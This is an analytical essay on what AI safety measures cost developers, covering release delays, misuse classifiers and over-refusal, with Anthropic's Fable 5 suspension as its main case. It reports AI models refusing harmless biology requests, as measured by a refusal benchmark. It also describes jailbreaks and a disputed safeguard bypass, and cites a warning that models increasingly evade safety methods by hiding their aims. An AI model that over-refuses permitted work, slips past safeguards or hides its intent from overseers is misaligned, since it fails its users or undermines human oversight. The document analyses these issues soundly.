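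Delaying development costs much more than delaying a release. Suppose that a company finishes four models in a year and that each adds $100 million a week to its margin. If it holds back one finished model for eight weeks but keeps working on the next, it loses $800 million. If it stops development for eight weeks, all four models arrive eight weeks late, and it loses 4 × $800 million = $3.2 billion. Rivals also gain eight weeks on it. Anthropic no longer promises to pause development unilaterally.

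A late release can still affect research indirectly. Sales pay for chips, so a developer short of money may have to train a smaller model. But during the delay, the developer can run experiments on chips that would have served customers. For a company with more than $100 billion available, missing a few weeks of sales hardly limits research, and the extra chips might speed it up.

This easier kind of delay also gives less protection. Keeping a model from the public stops outsiders from misusing it, but does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Anthropic's prospectus warns that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of future models. Someone mainly worried about loss of control would want the company to test a model before its own staff rely on it, which could slow development.

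### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the first Claude

Developers were holding back models before there was much of a market for them. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and released the model in stages over the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the strategy came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell at the time, so waiting cost it almost no profit.

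OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. During those months, the company brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also made the model more accurate and better at following instructions, so the whole delay can't be attributed to safety.

OpenAI's staff were using GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support before its release, and Microsoft's Bing search engine was running on it by February 2023. During the delay, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Within weeks, ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world. Customers who wanted something better than GPT-3.5 had few alternatives, so OpenAI probably lost few of them because of the delay.

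Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and its leaders have since said they worried that a release would set off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Claude went on sale on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, when millions of people were already using a chatbot.

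Anthropic had almost no customers to lose in 2022, so c × M × T comes out near zero, but this misses its real loss, the customers it never gained. For a newcomer, M should be the margin it would have earned from those customers, which can only be guessed. Anthropic was also small and had little spare computing capacity, so it might not have been able to serve millions of people. The decision may well have lost it the lead in consumer chatbots, but the company still earned $11.6 billion in a single quarter less than four years later.

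### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security holes in every major operating system and web browser, including some holes that were 27 years old. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about forty companies access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of the announcement.

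In early June Anthropic added about 150 organizations. By then the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities. On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, the version guarded by misuse classifiers, on general sale.

The wait lasted about two months, roughly the eight weeks of the worked example, but safety may not account for all of it. Anthropic was short of computing power, and a model this large is expensive to serve. Richard Whaling, a security researcher, told Fortune (2026) in April that the company might have had reasons besides safety. If a chip shortage would have delayed a general release until May anyway, safety caused only the delay after that. Anthropic tied the June release to finishing its safeguards, so safety probably caused some of the delay.

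A limited release also lets a company keep some of the benefits it would lose by delaying the release entirely. Partners supply feedback, and the publicity can win customers. Another expert told Fortune that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who influence what large companies buy. Stratechery's essay mentions cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Even if the warnings were sincere, potential customers learned from them that Anthropic had an exceptionally strong model, which could have raised demand for it when it went on sale.

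Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.8 billion to $11.6 billion, even though the public could not buy its strongest model, Mythos, for nearly all of that quarter. Older models were evidently selling extremely well, but these figures don't show how much more Anthropic would have earned with Mythos on general sale.

### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had apparently never forced a commercial AI product offline before, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

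The cause was a report that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that the bypass was serious. It says the demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a workaround. It also cites users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as a sign of their strength. Within three days of the launch, many customers thought the safeguards were too strict, while the government thought they were too weak.

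On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

The suspension of Fable 5 offers some useful evidence about delayed releases because Anthropic did not choose it. A company normally chooses when to delay, and it may pick a time when rivals are far behind or chips are short, so voluntary delays will tend to seem to do the company little harm. But customers had already started using Fable 5, and losing a working product may annoy them more than waiting for a new one. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees, so it could have slowed research, whereas an ordinary delay leaves staff free to use the model.

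Anthropic's second-quarter results are some evidence that the suspension did not do serious commercial damage. The company had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue*. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, about 6 percent higher, and operating profit was $974 million.

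This is weak evidence that making a model unavailable costs a company little. The press reported the forecast on 20 May, almost three weeks before Fable 5's launch, and it is unclear whether the forecast included any sales of the new model. A company raising money also has a reason to give investors a figure it expects to beat. Business was growing so fast that a forecast could easily be wrong by more than the effect of the suspension.

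The suspension covered only 18 of the quarter's 91 days. Revenue averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 would have raised sales by 10 percent (an assumed figure), the suspension cost about $230 million. That is 2 percent of the quarter's revenue and a third of the amount by which Anthropic beat its forecast, so the total would have looked healthy with or without that loss.

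Anthropic's other models also kept running. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 that evening, and Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models. The quarter's results therefore reflect the loss of one new model by a company with good substitutes. A developer whose only strong product went offline would lose far more.

The effect of customers leaving would mostly have appeared in the third quarter, when growth slowed to about 47 percent. But that figure doesn't separate departures over the three weeks without Fable 5, or the effect of the storage rule, from other causes. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts alone took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

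Anthropic could run a better test with its own records. It could compare spending over the following months between customers who used Fable 5 heavily during its three days and similar customers who had not yet tried it. Mythos 5 also returned to some companies before others, which allows another comparison, although the early group was selected and probably differed from the rest.

Forecasters expected the main damage to be financial uncertainty rather than lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares predictions made before and during the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. But the estimated chance that the company would go public by then fell from about 88 to 78 percent, because the government had shown it could switch off the company's best product at short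 notice. After the order ended, most of this effect on the forecasts disappeared. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the date FutureSearch had considered most likely during the suspension.

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the suspension as a business risk and warns that something similar could happen again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also quotes a warning about "material revenue losses". That quote follows an account of the company's February dispute with the Defense Department, so it isn't an estimate of what the June suspension cost.

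The suspension happened because the government thought Anthropic's safeguards had failed, so it would also be misleading to count it simply as a drawback of being careful. To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. If it had known about the method before the launch, it could have done some of that work before release, and customers would have had a later launch but no sudden shutdown. A developer considering another week of testing should therefore weigh the delay against the expected losses from shutdowns that the testing might prevent. It is uncertain whether more testing would have helped Anthropic, because it had already tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outside help, and it still disagrees with the government about whether the method was dangerous.

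## When backlash is evidence about other safety costs

People who argue from refusals rarely attempt a calculation like the one for delays. They see angry posts about a chatbot and conclude that security, testing and waiting must be costly too. The posts support this conclusion only if they would be more likely in a world where those measures are costly than in one where they aren't.

### How far complaints should move an estimate

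Bayes' rule turns that condition into arithmetic. Let H be the claim that unseen safety work is steeply costly, meaning that security, evaluations, interpretability and delay together cost a careful developer enough to put it behind its rivals. Let E be a wave of complaints about refusals. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so someone who gives H a 30 percent chance starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If complaints are 1.2 times as likely when H is true, the odds rise to 0.51, a probability of 34 percent. If they are 3 times as likely, the odds rise to 1.29, a probability of 56 percent. The table shows examples of assumed probabilities that would produce these ratios.

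| Chance of complaints if H is true | Chance of complaints if H is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 81% |

The likelihood ratio can be high only if complaints would be rare when unseen safety work costs little, and there is little reason to expect that. A company with free security and instant tests would still have content rules, and its chatbot would refuse some requests for jokes and some questions about cheating in video games. If the chance of a backlash in that world is 80 percent, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a backlash can raise a 30 percent probability that the unseen work is costly to 35 percent at most.

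Ten thousand posts about one badly tuned classifier count as roughly one piece of evidence because they have a single cause. Treating just ten of them as independent, and applying a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to each, would wrongly raise the probability to 73 percent.

The ratio could still be well above 1 if the cost of refusals is linked to the cost of other safety work. Both might use the same mechanism, draw on the same budget, come from the same company culture or affect the same public reputation.

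### The same mechanism

Misuse classifiers are catastrophic-risk safety work, and users experience them as refusals or fallbacks. If complaints reflect how much classifiers hinder users, they should appear after a developer makes its classifiers broad, and come mostly from people who work near the blocked topics. This is roughly what happened with Fable 5. Customers objected to how often it refused, and in September Axios described Anthropic as dialling back some of the safeguards in response.

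The mechanism is also used beyond that model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and everything else the models read, including files and search results. So a user can trigger a fallback with text that someone else wrote.

Tests with biology requests suggest that refusals can depend more on the software around a model than on the model itself. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task but named different targets. In one set, the targets were a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin.

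Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others, but the uncertainty is large (roughly 6 to 78 times) because the test covered so few models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals were classed as safety policy refusals and seemed to follow a few stock templates. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals come from Anthropic's service rather than from the models, since a model reasoning about each case would presumably give more varied refusals.

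But a high refusal rate doesn't mean strong protection. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which subtracts a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on risky ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without getting better at catching the riskier prompts, most likely because it refused more harmless ones. Complaints about a classifier like that are good evidence that it is annoying, but they overstate how much annoyance the protection requires.

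None of this applies to a guarded data centre or an interpretability experiment, because no customer's request passes through either of them.

### The same budget

A developer might be willing to give up only so much for safety, so that whatever it gives up for one measure leaves less room for others. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this view, in which the developer picks the measures that reduce risk the most for each unit of usefulness lost and stops when it reaches its limit. Someone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to raise the limit.

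The model needs a common unit for usefulness. One unit Redwood Research suggests is the speed of the developer's progress compared with its speed if it ignored the risk. By that measure, security rules that slow all research by 15 percent greatly reduce usefulness, while refusals to customers hardly matter unless they reduce the revenue that pays for research.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a more formal version of this tradeoff. Competing developers divide their money between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Spending more on safety leaves less for performance, so the model has a safety tax even though it includes no users or refusals.

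Complaints about refusals don't show that other safety measures sacrifice a lot of usefulness, even if a company limits the total usefulness it will give up for safety. Suppose that limit is 10 units and refusals use 6. Only 4 are left for everything else, so the company would do less security work and testing than it would otherwise. If better targeting then reduces the loss from refusals to 2 units, the company can give up twice as much for the other measures. The refusals don't show how much protection each unit provides in either case.

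To see whether budgets work like this, an outsider would need to know a company's spending before and after its refusal rate changed, and nobody outside the companies has those figures. Anthropic's figure for the share of computing that goes to safety research covers only one week in July, between Fable 5's launch and the first big reduction in the model's biology fallbacks.

There is better evidence that refusals and delay can substitute for each other. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), narrowing the biology classifier before launch would have delayed the model "by weeks or months". If delay had only minor downsides, Anthropic might have waited, and biologists would have had less to complain about. The backlash was therefore somewhat more likely if delay has serious downsides than if it doesn't. If it was twice as likely, someone who thought there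 was a 30 percent chance that delay has serious downsides should raise that to 46 percent.

The backlash is linked to the cost of delay, but the volume of complaints adds very little information once we know from Anthropic's explanation that it chose broad classifiers to avoid a delay. The choice also shows only that Anthropic thought annoying biologists was better than making everyone wait, which could be true whether the wait would have cost $50 million or $1 billion.

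The safety-usefulness model fails when a developer acts to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator or its own staff. Redwood Research points out that the developer will choose whatever satisfies that party, which may not be the measure that reduces risk with the least sacrifice. Fable 5's suspension is a possible example. Anthropic considered a bypass minor but added a classifier against it because the government disagreed. A measure adopted under such pressure is weak evidence of how much the company needed to give up for the same amount of safety.

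### The same company temperament

Companies run by cautious people may refuse more requests and also spend more on security and testing. If so, the companies that refuse the most should also do the most safety work that users don't see.

The top- and bottom-ranked companies fit this fairly well. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies. It got a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's models also had unusually high odds of refusing in the biology test. The French company Mistral came last, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In an older test on controlled substances, which Weidener and colleagues cite, a Claude model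 refused 73 percent of questions and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

The pattern does not hold for every company. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index and got a failing grade, but its Grok 4.20 refused more biology prompts than most of the models in the test. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also failed. Weidener and colleagues cite research showing that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions asked in Chinese far more often than foreign models do. These refusals come from political content rules, not efforts to prevent a catastrophe, so they don't show that a company is careful.

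A company's caution can also change quickly, or differ from one kind of safety to another. In June, Anthropic released its most heavily filtered model. A month later, the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic had therefore become stricter with its users while loosening its promises about development. In September, it relaxed its filters. That same week, OpenAI warned customers that new safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, Axios reported. Astra's ability in cybersecurity explains the difference better than a sudden change in either company's caution.

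If careful companies refuse more requests and also guard their model weights better, a wave of complaints about refusals is evidence that a company has good security. But even a perfect correlation between complaints and security wouldn't show that good security is expensive.

### The same public reputation

Refusals could give a company a reputation for being preachy or unreliable, and it could then lose sales even where refusals are not an issue. If so, we would expect people who had never had a request refused to avoid the company, or buyers of unrelated products to ask for better terms.

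Nobody seems to have measured this, and Kireyev followed users only within a conversation.

Anthropic does expect reputational damage from a different dispute. The company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Other customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies write such warnings to investors with lawsuits in mind, so this one doesn't show that any customers have left. But it makes it plausible that a dispute over one customer's use of a product could affect sales to many others.

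Reputation also combines effects that a cost estimate needs to separate. Before users objected to the hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI research, they had complained that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers said made the tool worse (Fortune, 2026). A poll of developers in June would have picked up annoyance about both, making it hard to tell how much was due to safety. A reputation for caution can also help sales, as it may have with security chiefs when Anthropic announced Mythos.

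If refusals badly damaged a company's reputation, the lost sales would be a cost of refusing. They would be a cost of security or testing only if customers also held those against the company, and it's hard to see why a bank would think less of a supplier for guarding its models well.

The shared mechanism is the best supported of the four links, but it applies only to misuse classifiers. The choice between refusals and delay also makes complaints slightly informative about delay. For security, interpretability and most testing, even a ratio of 1.2 seems generous.

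### Costs that better targeting can reduce

People who cite a backlash as evidence that safety is costly also tend to treat the cost as permanent. How far it can fall depends on the safety measure.

Better targeting can remove false positives. Anthropic describes its classifier as having a safety margin, meaning that it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless because a clever attacker could make a dangerous request look like one of them. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier would still generally catch dangerous requests. By 7 August, these changes had cut biology fallbacks by 85 percent, so June's rate overstated the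 lasting burden of the protection by a factor of nearly seven.

Targeting works less well on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a perfect understanding of such a request wouldn't reveal what the sender intends to do with the answer, so only information about the customer, such as from vetting, can reduce refusals of legitimate requests.

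Delaying a release is different again, because a more accurate classifier doesn't reduce the margin the developer loses each week. Everyone without early access waits equally long, whether or not they would have asked a dangerous question. Security is similar, because a shielded building costs the same however many thieves try to get in.

Most complaints about Fable 5's refusals were about false positives, the safety cost that fell fastest. These complaints are therefore a particularly poor guide to the costs of waiting and security, which might stay the same for years.

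### When nobody complains

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a measure is cheap because nobody objects to it. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that customers will say nothing about a developer's security if it is cheap, and a 97 percent chance if it is steeply costly. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97/0.99, or 0.98, so someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the security was steeply costly should lower that estimate only to 29.6 percent when customers say nothing.

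A lack of complaints is informative only where we would expect people to complain. If a developer blocks a whole field of science and no scientist objects, the block probably hinders its users very little. But customers don't post about approvals that slow down a company's researchers, or about the $1.32 billion in the earlier example of an eight-week delay. The people who know about these costs are employees and investors, who often can't discuss them in public.

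Safety measures can lose a company sales without causing backlash, because some affected customers don't know about them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and some testers withheld their private prompts because of the retention rule. A company choosing between AI models might then have found no score for Fable 5, or a score that partly reflected the weaker model, and bought something else.

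The people who bear the unseen costs of safety can give better evidence of them than backlash does. Some outside testers who used to get weeks with a model now get days, which would be much less likely if delaying a release did developers little harm. A survey of a developer's researchers about time lost to security rules would be better still, but the developer would have to publish it.

### How the cost changes with capability

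Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats the cost of safety as a curve that depends on how capable the technology is, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a single number.

Let C be the capability of a dangerous technology and S(C) the level of safety needed to avert the risk at that point. Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both by the work normally needed to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months, so that they share a unit. The safety tax is then

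t(C) = S(C) / C

For some problems, S levels off once somebody finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals and now add only a little extra data to each message. For other problems, such as computer security, S keeps rising because each new layer of technology gives attackers something new to exploit. Most problems fall in between, requiring a large one-off effort and then a smaller permanent one.

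The table uses invented figures to show what such a curve might look like.

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $120 billion | 12% |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | 5% |

A developer at the second row could measure its safety tax perfectly and get 10 percent, but by the third row the tax would be 50 percent. To get there safely, the developer would have to spend another $90 billion on safety while spending another $100 billion on capability, or 90 cents for every extra dollar. A company that had planned on a steady 10 percent would have spent $20 billion on safety when it needed to spend $100 billion.

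Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranks what makes such a curve hard to cope with: how high the peak is, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and where the tax finally settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to manage. If safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, companies and governments will need very serious coordination. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or somewhat beyond human ability. If so, today's chatbots are on the early part of the curve.

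The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate line for each level of risk, like the contours on a map. The lines run close together when people understand a danger well, because a little more spending then reduces the risk a lot. With AI the lines may be far apart, so two people who agree about the technology could still disagree enormously about the size of the safety tax because one tolerates more risk.

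The burden of Anthropic's biology safeguards rose and fell in this way on a small scale. It would have seemed trivial in May, before Fable 5, and ruinous for biologists in June, but most of the excess had gone by August. This is one safety measure at one company, and refusals are only part of its burden, but it shows how misleading it can be to judge a measure at a single moment.

The measures will probably change too. Much of the work that Cotton-Barratt's peak would require, such as checking AI systems that do a company's research, happens where chatbot users can't see it. Some of it can't start until those systems exist, so a developer would have to wait even if it had prepared everything else in advance. Cotton-Barratt mentions this complication but leaves it out of the curve.

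Complaints about chatbot refusals could understate how much refusals will disrupt later systems as easily as overstate it. A chatbot user can rephrase a refused question or ignore the refusal. But AI agents increasingly do long jobs with many steps, and Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. If an agent's job has 20 steps and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a refusal, the chance that the job fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. In the earlier illustration, the same 2 percent rate cut short only 0.2 percent of conversations. A fallback would let the job continue with a weaker model, which may be good enough for some steps and useless for others.

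## How critics and companies use the evidence when they argue about racing

Critics of AI companies cite complaints about refusals as evidence that safety is unpopular, while Anthropic has cited similar complaints as evidence that its safeguards are strong. But when developers explain why they won't slow down alone, they mostly talk about their rivals.

### The fight over the word "safety"

The best-known case for treating AI safety as censorship is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen argues that moderation rules on social media began with a small class of terrible content and kept growing because governments and campaigners always found more speech to restrict. He expects the same to happen with AI, and to matter more, because people may come to do most things through AI systems.

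This is a serious argument against content rules. Fable 5's biology safeguards fitted the pattern when Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons to rerouting most biology questions, but Anthropic reversed most of that change within two months. The argument also doesn't apply to guarding a data centre, which stops thieves without restricting speech.

Andreessen distinguishes the risk of extinction from the risk of harmful speech more carefully than people who argue from chatbot refusals do. He notes that people who fear extinction resent losing the word "safety" to people who worry about speech. He dismisses the fear of extinction on the separate ground that AI is code and has no wants of its own. His case for building as fast as possible rests on the benefits of AI and the danger that China will get ahead, so it would be no stronger or weaker if chatbots never refused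 anything.

US policy in 2025 made a similar separation. In July, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its examples of the problem include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The same day, the administration published an AI Action Plan whose title begins *Winning the Race*. The plan calls for research on interpretability and control, and for government tests of whether the strongest models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Recommending research involves little sacrifice, so the plan is weak evidence of how much the administration would give up for it. But people who disliked "woke" chatbots and wanted to win a race evidently saw no contradiction in asking for catastrophic-risk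 work.

People have good reason to confuse refusals meant to prevent catastrophe with refusals meant to avoid embarrassment. A chatbot may turn down an erotic story and a request for help with a plague in similar words, citing safety both times. Developers also train both kinds of refusal with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers who worried about catastrophe helped develop this technique, and companies then used it to keep their chatbots out of embarrassing news stories.

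Some critics think safety advocates blurred the meaning of "safety" on purpose. They argue that worries about bias and offensive speech had political support on the left while talk of extinction sounded absurd, so advocates used the first to make the second respectable. A less sinister explanation is that nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligent system, so researchers study a small fault in today's models and describe it as a step towards preventing a large one. Both have probably happened. But the people who write and enforce content rules are mostly not the people who study loss of control, even if they use tools that those researchers built.

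Since 2022, some people who fear an AI catastrophe have therefore advised companies to use different names for work on catastrophic risks and for restrictions on what chatbots say. They call visible refusals theatre, because a filter on the answers hides an ability that the model still has, and the public may think that somebody has dealt with the danger. They also worry about losing allies, since someone who has learned that "safety" means a lecture about a joke may not listen to a warning about engineered viruses. They want companies to admit when a refusal is about legal liability, because that irritates users less than a suggestion that the company knows what is best for them.

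A sceptic could reply that the quarrel between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction is older than ChatGPT and would continue even if the vocabulary changed. The evidence that the movement's reputation has suffered also consists largely of angry posts picked to support the claim. Researchers could get better evidence by asking half of a survey sample whether they support "AI safety rules" and the other half whether companies should test if a model can help make a biological weapon. A large gap between the answers would suggest that much of the hostility is to the word "safety".

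Britain and the United States have both renamed their AI safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, when the commerce secretary complained about censorship. Both continued to test models for dangerous abilities. The new names may protect that work politically, but they don't help a biologist who is annoyed because a real catastrophic-risk measure sent a harmless question to a weaker model.

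Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, also distinguishes catastrophic risk from everyday harm. But in comments published by the institute, Khlaaf objects that since Anthropic's first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

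Some safeguards help prevent both everyday harm and catastrophe. A classifier that blocks the writing of exploits, for example, hinders petty thieves as well as hostile states. When these goals compete for researchers' time, Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer, and the answer depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. But her view doesn't support the argument from refusals, because reducing chatbot errors might well mean more replies of "I don't know", and participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with those than with wrong answers.

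### Refusals as a test of control

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander connected the two kinds of safety in another way, in *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That The World's Leading AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs* (2022). OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from saying offensive things, but users got it to say them within days. His argument is that the company didn't reliably get the behaviour it trained for, and it doesn't depend on whether offensive answers hurt anyone.

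A failure rate that is acceptable for jokes can be intolerable for biological weapons. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 people a year try to get a rude limerick, about one succeeds, and little harm is done. If 1,000 attempts a year concern a biological weapon, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Developers still can't promise perfect control over what a model says. In its June statement on the government's directive, Anthropic said it suspected that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways around its safeguards. It also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

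Still, a jailbroken chatbot may be a poor model of a rogue AI. It obeys the user instead of the company, while a rogue AI would act against the wishes of both. A developer can also make jailbreaks harder by putting better classifiers around the same model, without making the model itself less likely to go rogue. Anthropic's share prospectus contains evidence closer to Alexander's concern. Nolan reports that the company warned investors its models are getting better at evading some safety methods, for example by hiding what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

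If Alexander is right, unwanted refusals and successful jailbreaks both result from developers' imprecise control over their models. The same model might refuse to help a child with biology homework and then help an attacker who phrases a request cleverly. Research that gave developers finer control could reduce both failures, so more safety work might mean fewer refusals. Anthropic's experience with probes fits this, though it is only one example.

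### Complaints as proof of strong safeguards

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, it had to defend the model's safeguards against a government that thought they had failed. It argued in part that the safeguards "are so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad".

The complaints do support the second half of that sentence. They come from people whose harmless requests the classifiers flagged, so they are evidence of breadth, but breadth doesn't always mean strength. Making a single classifier's threshold stricter brings both more complaints and more protection. Between two different classifiers, the one that draws more complaints may not protect more, as these invented figures show.

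| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked per million | Dangerous requests blocked per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained, normal threshold | 500 | 95 |
| Well trained, strict threshold | 20,000 | 99 |
| Blocks anything containing certain words | 20,000 | 40 |

Users would complain equally about the last two, and the last one would be nearly useless against anyone who avoided the forbidden words.

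The timing of the complaints doesn't support Anthropic's inference either. Gizmodo reported that they began to pile up in a Reddit thread a few hours after the launch, and compared some of the blocked questions to a third-grader's biology homework. The complaints confirmed Anthropic's admission at launch that its safeguards were too broad. They weren't evidence of how well the classifiers stopped attackers, because an attacker who gets through has no reason to post about it.

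Anthropic understood the disputed bypass to consist of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, reviewed the technical account and called the bypass "the model working as intended", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's share sale. The White House considered the bypass very serious, but classified its evidence. If the White House was right, Fable 5's safeguards were too broad and also had a dangerous gap. The volume of complaints would have been the same whether or not it was right.

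Anthropic's statement also contains much better evidence than its line about annoyed users, which adds almost nothing. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is evidence about how well the safeguards resist attacks, although it is limited by the testers' skill and time.

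According to the same statement, the 30-day storage rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A company has a reason to stress such costs to a government that doubts its seriousness, because a company that didn't believe in a safeguard would be less willing to bear them. Mowshowitz, after a close reading of the October prospectus, thinks Anthropic is downplaying to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. So what a developer says publicly about the cost of safety may depend on its audience, and figures from its accounts would be better evidence.

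### Why developers won't slow down alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, in September 2023. The policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. From the start, it also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them, though many people remembered only the pause requirement.

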